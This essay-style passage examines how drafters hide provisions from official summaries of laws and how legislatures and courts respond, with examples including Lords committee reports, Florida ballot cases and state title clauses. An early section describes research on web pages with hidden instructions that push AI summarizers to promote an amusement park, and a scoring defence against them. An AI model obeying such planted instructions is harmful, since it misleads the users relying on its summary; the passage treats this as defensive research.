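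Choosing a second model from another company may not make its errors independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. In one set of tests, both were wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong.

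These models are old, and the tests didn't involve summaries. But if better models also tend to miss the same clauses, upgrading both summarizers could achieve little. If two models each miss 20% of provisions and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both will miss about 17% of provisions, slightly more than the 16% that two worse models would both miss if each missed 40% independently.

A drafter could still test different wordings on popular models, which is a reason for reviewers to use a model the drafter can't predict. Reviewers could also pair the model with a human author, who would probably overlook different things, though how different is unknown.

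### Scoring several summaries against each other

Jiang, Feng and Mehta propose a way to reward honesty when a model summarizes several sources. In their example, someone asks what to do in Paris today. Three web pages warn of severe weather and tell people to stay indoors. Two others promote an amusement park, with hidden instructions telling models to highlight it. An ordinary AI summary might recommend the park.

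Their system scores every page before letting it influence the summary. To score one page, the system drafts a summary from all the *other* pages and splits it into claims. A model then records whether each page supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. The score compares the page with each of the others and averages the results:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

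The subtraction prevents a page from scoring well by supporting every claim. Such a page would agree with others just as often on mismatched claims as on matched ones, so its expected score would be zero. The system drops pages with low scores and writes the final summary from the rest. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a page's owner, who wants to appear in the summary, does best by checking the facts and reporting them truthfully. In their tests on search questions, the method also made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate.

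This scoring method would not transfer easily to a bill, because a bill is a single source text with no independent pages to corroborate it. A legislature could instead score several summaries of the bill, such as the department's, the library's and a few by AI models. But the proof treats a source's silence on a claim as a fixed feature of the document, such as a result of its length, whereas a drafter hiding a provision leaves it out deliberately. Omitting a claim lowers a summary's expected score only in proportion to the share of claims omitted, so leaving out one claim in 40 would lower the water agency's score by about 2.5%.

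The method could penalize the one summary that mentions clause 11. Suppose that four authors rely on the agency's explanation and write that neighbors can always appeal, while the library's author reads the bill and disagrees. The library's summary would lose points even though it is correct. Jiang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the other sources are informative on average and that their errors are independent, but the errors are unlikely to be independent if those sources all worked from the same memorandum. Dropping the agency's summary also wouldn't punish the agency much, because the agency could still publish it.

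Judging each source on claims drawn from the other sources does seem a useful part of the method. A legislature could list every provision that appears in any independent summary, then ask the department why its own summary omits some of them. If the summaries conflicted on clause 11, staff could settle it by reading the clause, an option that someone comparing web pages about Paris may not have.

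### The case against a second summary

Good independent summaries take many hours to write. In 2017–18, the Parliamentary Library spent 18,418 hours on 295 publications, or about 62 hours each, though these ranged from blog posts to research papers. AI might eventually reduce this work, but it requires funding first. CRS has asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and developers. The Library of Congress wants $5.4 million for an AI platform that would serve CRS and help organize its own collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). These sums are tiny compared with a federal budget bill, but a small town council would find it hard to justify even one full-time analyst.

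Delay may be a stronger objection. A legislature could refuse to vote until it has an independent summary, but then a slow summary writer could hold up an urgent bill. If the legislature exempts urgent bills, the government has a reason to call more of its bills urgent.

The drafter can also try to influence an independent author. In Australia, government agencies can complain to the Parliamentary Librarian about a digest. This is fair, because digests can contain mistakes, but it mostly pushes authors to be less critical. The water agency might complain if a digest described clause 11 too harshly, but if the digest left the clause out, the neighbors wouldn't know to complain. An author who wants to avoid trouble could learn to write less about awkward clauses without being told to.

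Legislators may also stop looking for harmful provisions themselves. After hearing how few AI summaries had met CRS's standards, Representative Julie Johnson of Texas warned against a "false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. A summary by a respected library could create the same false sense of security.

In the earlier example, 20 offices each have a 6% chance of checking a bill. Suppose that each check finds a hidden provision 60% of the time. The chance that at least one office finds it is then about 52%. If the offices come to trust a new digest and each office's chance of checking falls to 1%, the chance that at least one finds the provision falls to about 11%. The digest would then have to catch about 46% of hidden provisions to make up the difference. If it caught only 30%, more of them would get through than with no digest.

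## Review of official summaries by parliaments and courts

A legislature without the resources to write a second summary of every law can check the department's summary instead. Courts similarly review summaries of ballot measures when someone sues. In both cases, the reviewing body needs some way to make the drafter fix a bad summary.

### The Lords committee that reads explanatory memoranda

British ministers issue hundreds of sets of rules a year, known as *secondary legislation*, under powers granted by earlier acts of Parliament. Parliament can reject these rules but can hardly ever amend them, and peers learn what they do largely from the department's explanatory memorandum.

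The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee examines these rules and can draw them to the "special attention" of the House. One ground for doing so is that the explanatory material gives too little information to understand clearly what the policy is meant to achieve and how it will work, so a memorandum can fail this test even if every sentence in it is true.

In October 2025, the Home Office changed the immigration rules for dependants of stateless people. Its original explanatory memorandum (EM) gave no reason for the change and left out the court case that had prompted it, according to *Lords committee criticises poor explanations and missing information*, an article from the immigration-law information service EIN. The House of Lords committee said this continued "a trend of unacceptable EMs from the Home Office".

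The committee also objects to wording that is true only in a narrow sense. In September 2025, the Home Office suspended the route by which refugees could bring their partners and children to Britain, and called this a "temporary pause" in the memorandum. Four weeks later, the prime minister announced plans to end automatic family reunion rights. Mike Tapp, the migration minister, saw no contradiction, because the route would reopen with changes. The committee replied that the route would not meaningfully be the same without the automatic right. The policy may have changed after officials wrote the memorandum, but a peer who read "temporary pause" would have expected the old rules to return.

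### How often the committee complains

The UK Parliament's log *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) draws the special attention of the House* lists 62 instruments that the committee reported for insufficient explanation, the latest in November 2025. A companion log, Procedure Browser's *Considered by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC)*, has 6,596 entries for instruments the committee considered. On these figures, the committee reported a little under 1% of instruments for insufficient explanation, though the two logs may not start on the same date.

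The real rate of poor explanations is probably higher. Committee staff often ask a department for missing information first, and the committee may not complain if the staff get it. The 20 latest entries in the log also include no changes to the Immigration Rules, although the committee criticized the material for three sets of such changes between July and October 2025.

When Tapp gave evidence that October, Lord Kerr, a committee member, cited a table in which the Home Office had the worst record. The department also produces the most instruments, which may partly explain its record. Dan Hobbs, a senior Home Office official, replied that the committee had criticized only four of the department's 81 instruments in the current Parliament, or about 5%, compared with 6.7% before. The exchange is in the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Poor explanatory material accompanying Home Office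 immigration rules changes* (2025).

Lord Russell pointed out that nearly all the problem cases were in politically sensitive areas. This weakens Hobbs's defence considerably, because a 95% pass rate, like a coverage score that weights every clause equally, gives a change to a fee the same weight as a change to who may live in the country.

### What happens when a department doesn't comply

In July 2025, the Home Office tightened the conditions for Skilled Worker visas and stopped care providers from recruiting abroad. The memorandum contained no estimate of the effect. Under questioning, the department eventually disclosed that it expected grants of Skilled Worker visas to fall by around 40%. The committee called the omission of this figure from the department's first answers "both inexplicable and inexcusable", as quoted in EIN's *Skilled worker immigration reforms introduced without necessary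 impact assessment* (2025).

The committee asked for a full impact assessment by September 1 because the parliamentary process for the change would end on September 16. The Home Office missed the deadline. Tapp appeared before the committee on October 28, six weeks after the process had ended, and promised the assessment by the end of the year.

Tapp said that departments had disagreed about how employers would behave, but that settling the disagreement would not have changed the policy. Lord Pack asked why information good enough to base a decision on wasn't good enough to publish. Tapp compared the decision to buying a car, where a bad gearbox would put a buyer off but a worn tire would not. The committee said in its report that the car buyer at least knows about the tire, while Parliament was "entirely in the dark".

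Hobbs gave a better reason for haste when he said that a delay could have set off a "closing down sale" as employers rushed to recruit before the rules changed. But the department could have acted quickly and still published a range of estimates, as the committee suggested.

Some of this may be because ministers who have worked closely on a policy find it hard to see what an outsider needs to know. Pack raised this possibility after asking what explanatory material was for. Tapp had begun his answer by describing how he used it to make sure he had all the information.

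The government had already promised in 2023 to remind ministers why good explanations matter, according to UK Parliament's *Government undertakes to provide better explanations of proposed law* (2023). The promise came after the committee had reviewed 700 instruments and complained that it "too often" had to ask basic questions, as Local Government Lawyer reported. The committee questioned the Home Office about poor information in March 2024 and again in October 2025, when a different party was in power, and its chair saw no noticeable improvement.

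In March 2026, the Home Office cut refugees' permission to stay from five years to 30 months, without an impact assessment for that change. Outside groups estimated that it would require between 1.1 and 1.9 million reviews of refugees' status over ten years. The department disputed these figures but offered none of its own. A Lords committee published its criticism of the changes on the day the new rules came into force, according to EIN's *Lords committee concerned Home Office has not fully thought through recent immigration* (2026). A committee member told the House in April that officials had been unable to explain how the rules would work, according to Parallel Parliament's *Statement of Changes in Immigration Rules Debate* (2026).

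The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee has limited powers. Its terms of reference, summarized in its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026), let it decide whether to draw an instrument to the attention of the House, but any further action is up to the House. A department that ignores the committee risks only harsh criticism in a report and some embarrassment. Still, the committee did get the 40% figure from the Home Office, and the October 2025 changes came with a full impact assessment.

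This committee doesn't review bills, but another Lords committee checks the powers that a bill gives ministers to make further law. Departments must send that committee a memorandum identifying and justifying each power. This amounts to a coverage check for one kind of provision, though it might miss clause 7 of the water-plant bill because the agency could argue that declaring an emergency is an ordinary decision, not a new law.

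### The Australian Senate's stronger sanction

The Australian Senate's Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation Committee applies a very similar test to explanatory material. If a minister's answers don't satisfy it, the committee can give notice of a motion to disallow the instrument. Under the Legislation Act 2003, the instrument lapses automatically if the motion is still unresolved after 15 sitting days. Delay therefore hurts the government, whereas the Home Office lost nothing by letting September 16 pass. The committee normally withdraws its notice once the minister has dealt with the problem.

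The Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee can't do this, and the Senate may pass a bill despite the committee's concerns. The committee's advantage is that it checks bills against a fixed list of principles, whatever the department chose to put in the memorandum. The principles cover administrative powers that a bill defines too loosely, as in clause 7, and decisions that nobody can review, as in clause 11, so the committee would probably write to the minister about both clauses. It often asks ministers to add their answers to the explanatory memorandum.

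### Review by the other party in Congress

In Congress, the people who check a committee report include the drafter's political rivals. A staff director or chief counsel on the majority side reviews the draft, and then the minority's staff usually get to see it. According to Cross, the minority's staff can insist on corrections and, if the majority refuses, publish separate minority views. The majority may read those views in advance and add a rebuttal. Some committees have written this exchange into their rules.

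Cross uses the practice to answer Justice Antonin Scalia, who argued that courts should ignore committee reports partly because members of Congress neither write nor read them. Cross accepts that members may not supervise the reports directly, but says that rival staff check them instead.

This is a good answer for false statements, since opponents have a strong reason to correct them, but it is less convincing for omissions. Minority staff will look for provisions that hurt their own side, but they have little reason to expose one that both parties want, and they can easily miss one that neither party has thought about. According to Howard Coble, negotiators' staff from both parties could have objected to the 1999 copyright amendment, and nobody did.

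One of Cross's interviewees also said that the minority may get too little time for a detailed review. Cross recommends that committees require the review in their rules, extend it to the most partisan reports and set a minimum period for it. The minimum period might do the most to expose hidden provisions, because the minority needs time to read the bill as well as the report.

### Florida's rule against hiding the effect

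Courts rarely strike down a law over a misleading explanatory memorandum, because they presume that legislators had the text of the law itself. Some American states, however, void provisions that a bill's title doesn't mention. Courts protect voters more than legislators, because the summary may be all that voters see when they vote on a measure.

Florida law requires a ballot summary to explain a measure's chief purpose in clear and unambiguous language. In *Askew v. Firestone* (1982), the legislature had proposed an amendment that, according to its summary, would ban former legislators from lobbying for two years unless they disclosed their finances. The summary was accurate, but it didn't mention that Florida already had a two-year ban with no exception for disclosure, which the amendment would have loosened. The state supreme court took the measure off the ballot because of this omission.

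*Armstrong v. Harris* (2000) went further by striking down a constitutional amendment that Florida voters had approved. Florida's constitution had prohibited "cruel or unusual" punishment, while the US Constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual" punishment. The amendment changed "or" to "and" and required state courts to follow the US Supreme Court's interpretation. The legislature presented the amendment to voters as preserving the death penalty, and about 73% voted yes in 1998.

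The Florida court struck the amendment down by four votes to three. The death penalty was already law, and the summary did not make clear that the amendment would remove a separate state protection that applied to every kind of criminal punishment. The size of the majority among voters did not matter, because the court asked whether they had fair notice, not whether better notice would have changed the result. Voters approved a new version in 2002.

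### Ohio's redistricting vote

In 2024, Ohioans voted on a citizens' initiative to transfer the drawing of electoral districts from politicians to a citizens' commission. Frank LaRose, the Republican secretary of state and an opponent of the initiative, proposed the wording of the ballot summary. The state ballot board, which he chaired, adopted it by three votes to two.

Voters read that the measure would repeal "constitutional protections against gerrymandering" and that the new commission would be "required to gerrymander" districts to favor the two largest parties. The measure's supporters had described it as a ban on gerrymandering. Its text required each party's share of districts to correspond closely to the preferences of voters statewide.

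Ohio's constitution lets the court invalidate ballot language only if it would "mislead, deceive, or defraud the voters". The four justices in the majority, all Republicans, upheld most of the wording. They reasoned that the measure would repeal the existing rules, and that drawing districts to reach a particular balance between parties fits a dictionary definition of gerrymandering. They ordered the board to correct only the passages on public comment and on lawsuits against the maps.

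The three Democrats would have required much more. Justice Jennifer Brunner called the wording perhaps "the most stunningly stilted ballot language" Ohio voters would ever have seen. The dissent seems stronger on the central point. Most voters understand "gerrymander" to mean rigging a map, and the rule's stated purpose was to prevent that, even if a dictionary may allow the word for any map drawn with parties in mind. The measure lost by about 54% to 46%.

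The court had been stricter in 2012, when it ordered the board to rewrite its description of an earlier redistricting proposal because of material omissions and inaccuracies. It applied the same constitutional test both times, so the wording of a test only roughly predicts how much a court will defer to a summary's author.

### Missouri's missing repeal

A 2025 dispute in Missouri was closer to the Florida cases. Voters had put abortion rights into the state constitution in 2024. The legislature then proposed an amendment to repeal those rights, and wrote a summary that listed several of the amendment's other effects but not the repeal.

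A circuit judge ruled in September 2025 that the summary was insufficient and unfair, and sent it back for rewriting. In December, an appeals court found the revised wording still inadequate and wrote its own, telling voters directly about the repeal.

### Switzerland's wrong number

In February 2016, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to end the "marriage penalty", under which some married couples pay more tax than unmarried couples with the same income. The government had told voters that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-income married couples. In 2018 it admitted that the correct figure was about 454,000.

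The Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in April 2019, the first time it had done so for a nationwide vote. The initiative had failed with 49.2% of votes in favor. The court found the error serious and the result so close that accurate information might have changed it. It did not need to find that anyone had meant to mislead voters. The initiative's sponsors later withdrew it, and the vote never took place again.

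Checking the number against the initiative's text would not have caught this mistake, because the number came from tax statistics. Voters could not have looked up the correct number either, because the government published it only two years after the vote.

### What decides the cases

| Ruling | Author of the summary | Main complaint | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1982 | Legislature | Omitted the existing ban | Before the vote | Measure removed |
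| Florida, 2000 | Legislature | Omitted the loss of a state protection | Two years after | Amendment void |
| Switzerland, 2019 | Government | False figure | Three years after | Vote annulled |
| Ohio, 2024 | Board led by an opponent | Slanted wording | Before the vote | Mostly upheld |
| Missouri, 2025 | Legislature | Omitted the repeal | Before the vote | Wording replaced |

An omission can invalidate a summary in all three American states, at least when it conceals what voters would lose. In the Florida and Missouri cases, the summary described something the measure would do but left out the existing rule or right it would remove, much as Pennsylvania's legislature left out the judges' current retirement age. Summaries are more likely to survive complaints about loaded wording, as in Ohio, because a court that wants to defer can usually find some sense in which the words are accurate.

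The remedy depends at least as much on timing as on the test. Before a vote, a court can have a sentence changed, but afterwards it may have to overturn a result that people have relied on. In 2011, the Swiss court found that the government had badly misinformed voters about the cost of a corporate tax reform that narrowly passed in 2008, but it let the vote stand because businesses had planned around the new law. Annulling the vote on the marriage initiative disturbed nobody's plans because that initiative had failed.

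Reviewing summaries only before the vote would avoid this problem, but it would benefit drafters whose omissions are discovered only afterwards, and it would have excluded the Swiss error from review.

Drafters often argue that voters could have read the full text. The Florida court rejected this argument in 1982, saying that the job of informing the public should not fall only on the press and the measure's opponents. The Utah court took a similar view of Amendment D. The 2012 ballot experiment supports both courts, since hardly anyone in it opened the full text.

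### Judges as editors

The case for strict review is that drafters know what their measures do and can easily describe them honestly, while voters who rely on the summary have no practical way to protect themselves. Drafters also have the strongest reason to mislead, which is a reason for courts not to defer to them.

The objection to court review is that judges end up choosing political language. In 2023, Ohio's ballot board replaced "fetus" with "unborn child" in its description of an abortion-rights amendment, and the measure's supporters sued. Each side regards the other's term as propaganda. The court let "unborn child" stand, but many people would have seen either ruling as political. Where judges are elected with party labels, as in Ohio, the losing side will find it hard to believe that the law decided the case.

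A court that strikes a measure from the ballot over a misleading summary avoids writing new language, but the measure's supporters lose the chance to vote for it because of something its author did. Rewriting the summary lets the vote go ahead, but the judge then has to write the language that voters will read.

Courts could reduce the problem by being strict about missing legal effects and lenient about vocabulary. Judges can usually tell from the text whether a measure repeals an existing right, and adding a sentence about it requires little political judgment. This approach would have caught the omissions in Florida and Missouri and the power to override initiatives in Utah's Amendment D, and it would have kept the court out of the argument over "unborn child". But it would probably also have allowed Ohio's "required to gerrymander".

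## Rules that make the summary limit the text

A court could apply a fixed rule for whether the summary or the full text counts where they differ, instead of editing a misleading summary. Under some rules, a drafter who omitted a harmful provision from the summary could lose that provision.

### Four rules for a conflict

Under the *text rule*, the text prevails and the summary has no legal force. Under the *summary rule*, the summary prevails wherever the two conflict. The *omission rule* voids anything in the text that the summary fails to disclose. Under the *ambiguity rule*, the text prevails, but courts read unclear wording against whoever drafted it. The summary rule and the omission rule both create a *binding summary*, one that legally limits or overrides the text.

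In the water-plant bill, clause 11 suspends appeals during any "emergency period" the agency chooses to declare under clause 7. In its summary, the agency writes only that clause 7 "defines terms" and clause 11 "makes related changes to appeals".

| Rule | Clause 11 with the agency's summary | Clause 11 if the summary never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Stands | Stands |
| Summary | Probably stands, because a suspension is a "related change" | Stands, unless the summary promised that neighbors can always appeal |
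| Omission | Void only if the summary has to disclose effects as well as topics | Void |
| Ambiguity | Stands, because both clauses are clear | Stands |

The summary rule has little effect here because the agency promised nothing specific enough for the text to contradict. A drafter could protect almost any clause from the rule by describing the clause vaguely.

Under the omission rule, the result depends on how much the summary has to disclose. If mentioning appeals is enough, clause 11 stands. If the summary has to explain what happens to appeals, a court would strike out clause 11, and the neighbors could appeal under clause 10 at any time. Clause 7 would still define an emergency period, but the definition would have no effect.

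The ambiguity rule, which lawyers call *contra proferentem*, mostly applies to contracts that one side wrote, such as insurance policies. It would help the neighbors only if the agency had drafted clause 7 ambiguously. If the clause had referred to "a period of emergency declared by the agency", a court might have required a real emergency. But it covers any period the agency declares, so a court would have little to interpret.

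### Why the text prevails in statutes

Courts generally apply the text rule to statutes. In Australia, section 15AB of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 lets courts use explanatory memoranda and ministers' speeches only as aids to interpretation. The High Court explained this limit in *Re Bolton; Ex parte Beane* (1987).

Australian authorities used an act about visiting forces to arrest Douglas Beane, whom the United States wanted as a deserter. The minister who introduced the bill had told Parliament plainly that it covered deserters whether or not they came from a force visiting Australia. The court decided that the act didn't cover Beane and ordered his release. Three of the judges wrote that a minister's words can't replace the text of the law, even if Parliament accidentally failed to enact what it intended.

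The text rule protected Beane because the minister had described a wider power than the act contained. If official descriptions could extend an act, a department could gain powers just by claiming them in its memorandum. A binding summary should therefore be able to narrow a law but never extend it.

Even a summary that could only narrow the law would give its author some of the legislature's power, because legislators can amend a bill but normally can't amend the department's memorandum. But if they relied on the memorandum when they voted, the text rule enforces a clause they never knowingly approved.

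### When a description limits a contract

Contract law more readily holds drafters to their descriptions. In the English case *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* (1951), Mrs Curtis took a wedding dress to a cleaner's, where the assistant asked her to sign a paper. When she asked why, the assistant said the company would not accept liability for certain risks, including damage to the beads and sequins. The paper actually excluded liability for any damage, however it arose. The dress came back stained, and the company relied on the clause to deny liability.

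The Court of Appeal ruled for Mrs Curtis. Lord Justice Denning said the assistant had given a false impression of how far the clause went, and that it didn't matter that she did so innocently. The company could rely on the clause only for damage to the beads and sequins.

This comes close to an omission rule, because the company lost only the part of the clause that its assistant had not disclosed. A written summary could create the same false impression, so the landlord whose cover page mentioned only contact by email might be unable to enforce the hidden rent term.

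But Mrs Curtis won because she asked and got a misleading answer. If she had signed without any explanation, the clause would ordinarily have bound her. The rule in *Curtis* therefore gives a drafter a reason to avoid describing an awkward term at all.

US law requires pension plans to provide summaries that an average member can understand. Several federal appeals courts had let these summaries override the plan where the two conflicted, but the Supreme Court was less willing to do so in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011). In 1998, the insurer CIGNA had replaced its traditional pension with one based on individual account balances. Its summaries led employees to expect to do at least as well under the new plan, but many did worse.

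Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the Court, held that a summary's statements give members information *about* the plan but are not themselves the plan's terms. By law, the plan's sponsor, usually the employer, has the power to set those terms, while the plan's administrator writes the summary. CIGNA filled both roles, but at other companies a binding summary could let an administrator change a plan without the authority to do so. Breyer also feared that binding summaries would lead administrators to replace simple explanations with legal language.

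The ruling left open other remedies, including rewriting the plan if CIGNA had misled its employees. The lower courts later ordered the plan rewritten. The employees got much of what a binding summary would have given them, but only after more than ten years of litigation in which they had to prove the company had misled them.

### The Yazoo Act

American states have long applied an omission rule to statutes, treating the title as the summary. The rule dates back to one of the country's first major land scandals.

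In January 1795, Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres, in what is now mostly Alabama and Mississippi, to four companies for $500,000. The full title of the Yazoo Act, as it became known, appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). The title described a supplement to an earlier act that set aside land to pay state troops, and it declared Georgia's right to its unallocated territory "for the protection and support of the frontiers". It mentioned neither the companies nor a sale.

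According to the allegations in *Fletcher v. Peck*, the buyers had promised a share of the land to some of the legislators who voted for the act, so its title can't have fooled those legislators. The title could only have misled the others and the public. An honest title might have warned them, but it would not have stopped the bribery.

A new legislature annulled the sale in February 1796 and ordered officials to remove the act from the state's records. Two years later, the *Georgia Constitution of 1798* barred any law "containing any matter different from what is expressed in the title". The story that the Yazoo Act inspired this clause comes from Joseph Lumpkin, a Georgia judge whom Hill (1922) quotes in *McFarlin v. Board of Drainage Commissioners*. Lumpkin wrote in the 1840s that General James Jackson, a leading opponent of the sale, had asked for the clause because the act was "smuggled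 through the legislature". Lumpkin called this "traditionary history", so he was probably repeating what older lawyers had told him.

Most American states now have a similar rule. The Arizona Constitution's *Subject and title of bills* voids only the parts of an act that its title doesn't cover. Oklahoma's clause, *Subjects and titles*, has nearly the same effect but exempts general appropriation and revenue bills. This is a large exemption because budget bills are good places to hide a provision.

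### How courts apply title clauses

In June 2021, Arizona's legislature passed a set of bills to carry out the state budget. One bill's title listed the statutes the bill would amend and described it as "appropriating monies" and "relating to kindergarten through grade twelve budget reconciliation". The bill also stopped schools from requiring masks or COVID-19 vaccines and restricted what they could teach about race and sex. Other budget bills contained election rules and limits on vaccine requirements.

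Justice Lopez wrote in *Arizona School Boards Assoc v. State* (2022) that a reasonable person should be able to tell from an act's title what the act deals with. Arizona's courts don't require the title to be a complete index, and a provision needs only a natural connection to the subject in the title.

The state argued that a ban on mask requirements in schools obviously related to schools. The court replied that the title described the provisions as relating to the budget, but the challenged sections neither set aside money nor specified how to spend it. It also noted that suspending those sections during the lawsuit had not disrupted any spending in the main budget bill. The court struck out the hidden sections and left the rest of that bill in force.

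The legislature lost largely because it had chosen a narrow title. If the title had been "relating to schools", the mask ban would have had a natural connection to it. A clause that punishes drafters for leaving things out of a title encourages them to write titles so broad that they describe almost nothing.

### How broad titles weaken the rule

Georgia's courts decided early on that a provision missing from a title was still valid if the title ended with the words "and for other purposes". The Yazoo Act's title ended with those words, so on that reading the act might have been valid under the clause it supposedly inspired.

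Georgia later strengthened its constitution by also limiting each law to one subject. In 1873, the Supreme Court of Georgia suggested that this might leave the phrase "for other purposes" without force. Yet Hill relied partly on that phrase to uphold a drainage law in 1922, although he also found that the disputed provisions fit the law's main purpose.

Even without that phrase, a general title can cover a lot. An 1839 act "to incorporate" a railroad company also capped the taxes on its stock. Forty years later, in *Goldsmith, comptroller-general, vs. The Rome Railroad Company*, Justice Bleckley accepted that the cap was part of incorporating the company, because charters commonly contained such privileges. He warned that a strict reading would wipe out many good laws with equally vague titles. That concern is serious, but a legislator who saw the words "to incorporate" would not have learned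 that the state was giving up future tax revenue.

In a more recent example, Minnesota's legislature passed a law of more than 1,000 pages on the last day of its 2024 session. Its title began "relating to the operation and financing of state government". The law covered a child tax credit, pay for Uber drivers, veterinary licensing and much else. It also banned *binary triggers*, which make a gun fire once when the user pulls the trigger and again on release. A gun owners' group sued.

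In May 2026, in *Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus vs. Tim Walz, et al*, Judge Larkin upheld a lower court's decision to strike out the ban because the law covered more than one subject. The state had conceded that the ban had nothing to do with operating or financing the government. But on the same day, in another challenge to the same law, Larkin's court accepted the state's argument that "many" of the provisions related to the general subject, and concluded that under existing precedent this "seems to be good enough".

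Missouri goes further than many states by invalidating titles that are "too broad and amorphous to be meaningful", as well as those that leave something out. A trial judge upheld the title of a 2024 law "relating to public safety". In *Appellants' Initial Brief*, Roland (2026) asks the Missouri Supreme Court to apply the breadth test to that title, arguing that the phrase could cover most of what the legislature passes. The court described "public safety" as too broad in an earlier case but had no need to decide the point then, as the State of Missouri (2026) points out in defending the law.

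Roland also objects that the title listed 21 sections the law would repeal but did not identify the 29 new ones to be enacted "in lieu thereof". Eight of the 29 replaced nothing, including one that created a task force on cyberstalking. Members filed 2,324 bills in that year's session, so few legislators could have read each one to find out what the extra sections did.

A drafter can also widen the title as the bill grows. In 2025, a Missouri senator's bill "relating to ballot summaries" became one "relating to judicial proceedings" when the Senate added an unrelated power for the attorney general to appeal certain court orders. In *Sean Soendker Nicholson v. State of Missouri, et al* (2026), the Supreme Court of Missouri struck down the law under a different rule, which forbids legislators to change a bill's original purpose. The wider title did not protect the addition, because the court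 compared the final law with the bill's first title and contents.

Washington's supreme court also avoided the title question in September 2026. A lower court had struck down a voter-approved measure on natural gas partly because its title omitted some of its subjects. Chief Justice Stephens (2026), in *Climate Solutions, et al. v. State of Washington, et al*, upheld the result only on the ground that the measure had more than one subject. She noted that laws are limited to a single subject partly to keep hidden subjects from passing without scrutiny.

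These rules are useful against a gun ban in a budget law, but they would probably not catch clause 11 of the water-plant bill, because suspending appeals against licenses is clearly part of the subject of "An act relating to the licensing of water-treatment plants". The omission rule would catch the clause only if it applied to a fuller summary and required the agency to disclose the clause's effect.

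### How much of the law should fall

If a court strikes out only the hidden provision, the drafter has little reason not to try again. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Judge strikes down Minnesota trigger ban* reports that Justice Paul Anderson of the state's supreme court made this objection in 2000.

In the earlier example, the agency gains 10 from clause 11 and has a 6% chance of being caught before the vote. If it loses nothing by being caught then, hiding the clause has an expected payoff of 9.4 under the text rule. Suppose an omission rule gives the neighbors a 50% chance of getting the clause struck out before the agency benefits from it. The expected payoff falls by half, to 4.7, because the people the clause harms can look for it after the vote. Hiding the clause is still better for the agency than disclosing it and having legislators reject it.

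If the court instead struck down the whole bill, and the agency lost 40 as a result, the expected payoff would fall to about −14. The agency would then have a strong reason to disclose the clause.

Arizona's courts strike down an entire act if it covers more than one subject. One of the 2021 budget bills had 52 sections on about 30 subjects, from dog racing to the definition of a newspaper, and Lopez declared all of it void because judges could not tell which subject was the main one. In Missouri, a court struck down the ballot-summary rules along with the attorney general's new power, because the state could not show beyond a reasonable doubt that legislators would have passed the rules without that power.

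Voiding an entire law over a defective summary punishes people who had no part in writing the summary. If the Minnesota court had struck down the whole 2024 law, as the gun owners' group wanted, families could have lost a tax credit because of a provision about triggers. Larkin shared the trial judge's concern about the law's sprawl but followed the state supreme court, which had called voiding an entire act "draconian". Total invalidity would also encourage opponents of a law to look for trivial omissions that could void it.

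### People who relied on the text

The strongest objection to a binding summary for legislation is that someone other than the drafter may lose. In *Curtis*, the cleaning company had caused the misunderstanding, and only the company lost the protection of the clause. But suppose someone gets a license during an emergency period, reads clause 11, and spends millions building a water plant because nobody can appeal. If a court later voids the clause, the neighbors may be able to get the license revoked. The owner did nothing wrong and read the law itself, which is what we usually want people to do.

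The Yazoo sale caused the same difficulty. By the time Georgia annulled it, buyers had started reselling the land. In *Fletcher v. Peck*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not take land back from later buyers who had not known about the bribery. Congress eventually paid more than $4 million to people with claims to the land.

A court could void clause 11 only for future licenses, which would protect the owner. But the neighbors who found the hidden clause and paid for the lawsuit would still have the plant next door. Fewer people would bring such cases, so drafters would be more likely to keep their hidden provisions.

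Some states protect people who relied on a law by limiting how long others can challenge it. Iowa treats a defect in a bill's title or subject as cured once officials add the law to the state's code. Minnesota's government counted 15 other states with such a rule, although the gun owners' group replied that most of them require the legislature to reenact the code first. The Minnesota legislature passed the trigger ban in May 2024, and officials added it to the code on November 1. The group sued the following February, so Iowa's rule would have blocked the case. Larkin left the state supreme court to decide whether Minnesota should adopt that rule.

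Later amendments can have a similar effect. According to Court News Ohio's *Revised Laws on Soliciting Crime and Accident Victims Properly Enacted*, lower courts had refused to enforce restrictions that came from a bill with too many subjects. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the restrictions in August 2026 because legislators had since amended them.

A short deadline is fair to a lobbying group that followed the bill and knew about the provision when it passed, but much less fair to the water plant's neighbors. Existing plants have a year to apply for a license, so the agency might not use clause 11 until the deadline had passed. Starting the deadline period when the agency first uses the clause would be fairer to the neighbors but leave plant owners uncertain for longer.

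### Whether summaries would get worse

Bill titles offer some evidence for Breyer's fear that binding summaries would turn into legal documents. The title of Minnesota's 2024 law was at least five pages long, and it described each article and listed the statutes the law amended. Arizona's legislature also lists every affected section by number in its bill titles. These titles help lawyers find provisions, but few other people would learn much from them.

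A long title may also fail to disclose what matters. The State of Minnesota's *State Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) defended the trigger ban partly on the grounds that the law's title mentioned "modifying the definition of trigger activator". The state called this "incredibly specific", and the gun owners' group did know about the ban when it passed. But a reader who didn't know the existing law could not have told from those words that owning a binary trigger would become a crime. The water agency's phrase "defines terms" has the same problem.

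A legislature could reduce these problems by making only a short part of the summary binding. In that part, the department would have to list every provision that creates a crime, takes away an existing right or limits appeals, and describe the effect of each in a sentence or two. A court could void any such provision if the list omitted it or the description concealed its effect. The rest of the summary could remain informal, so an imperfect sentence about fees would not invalidate part of the law.

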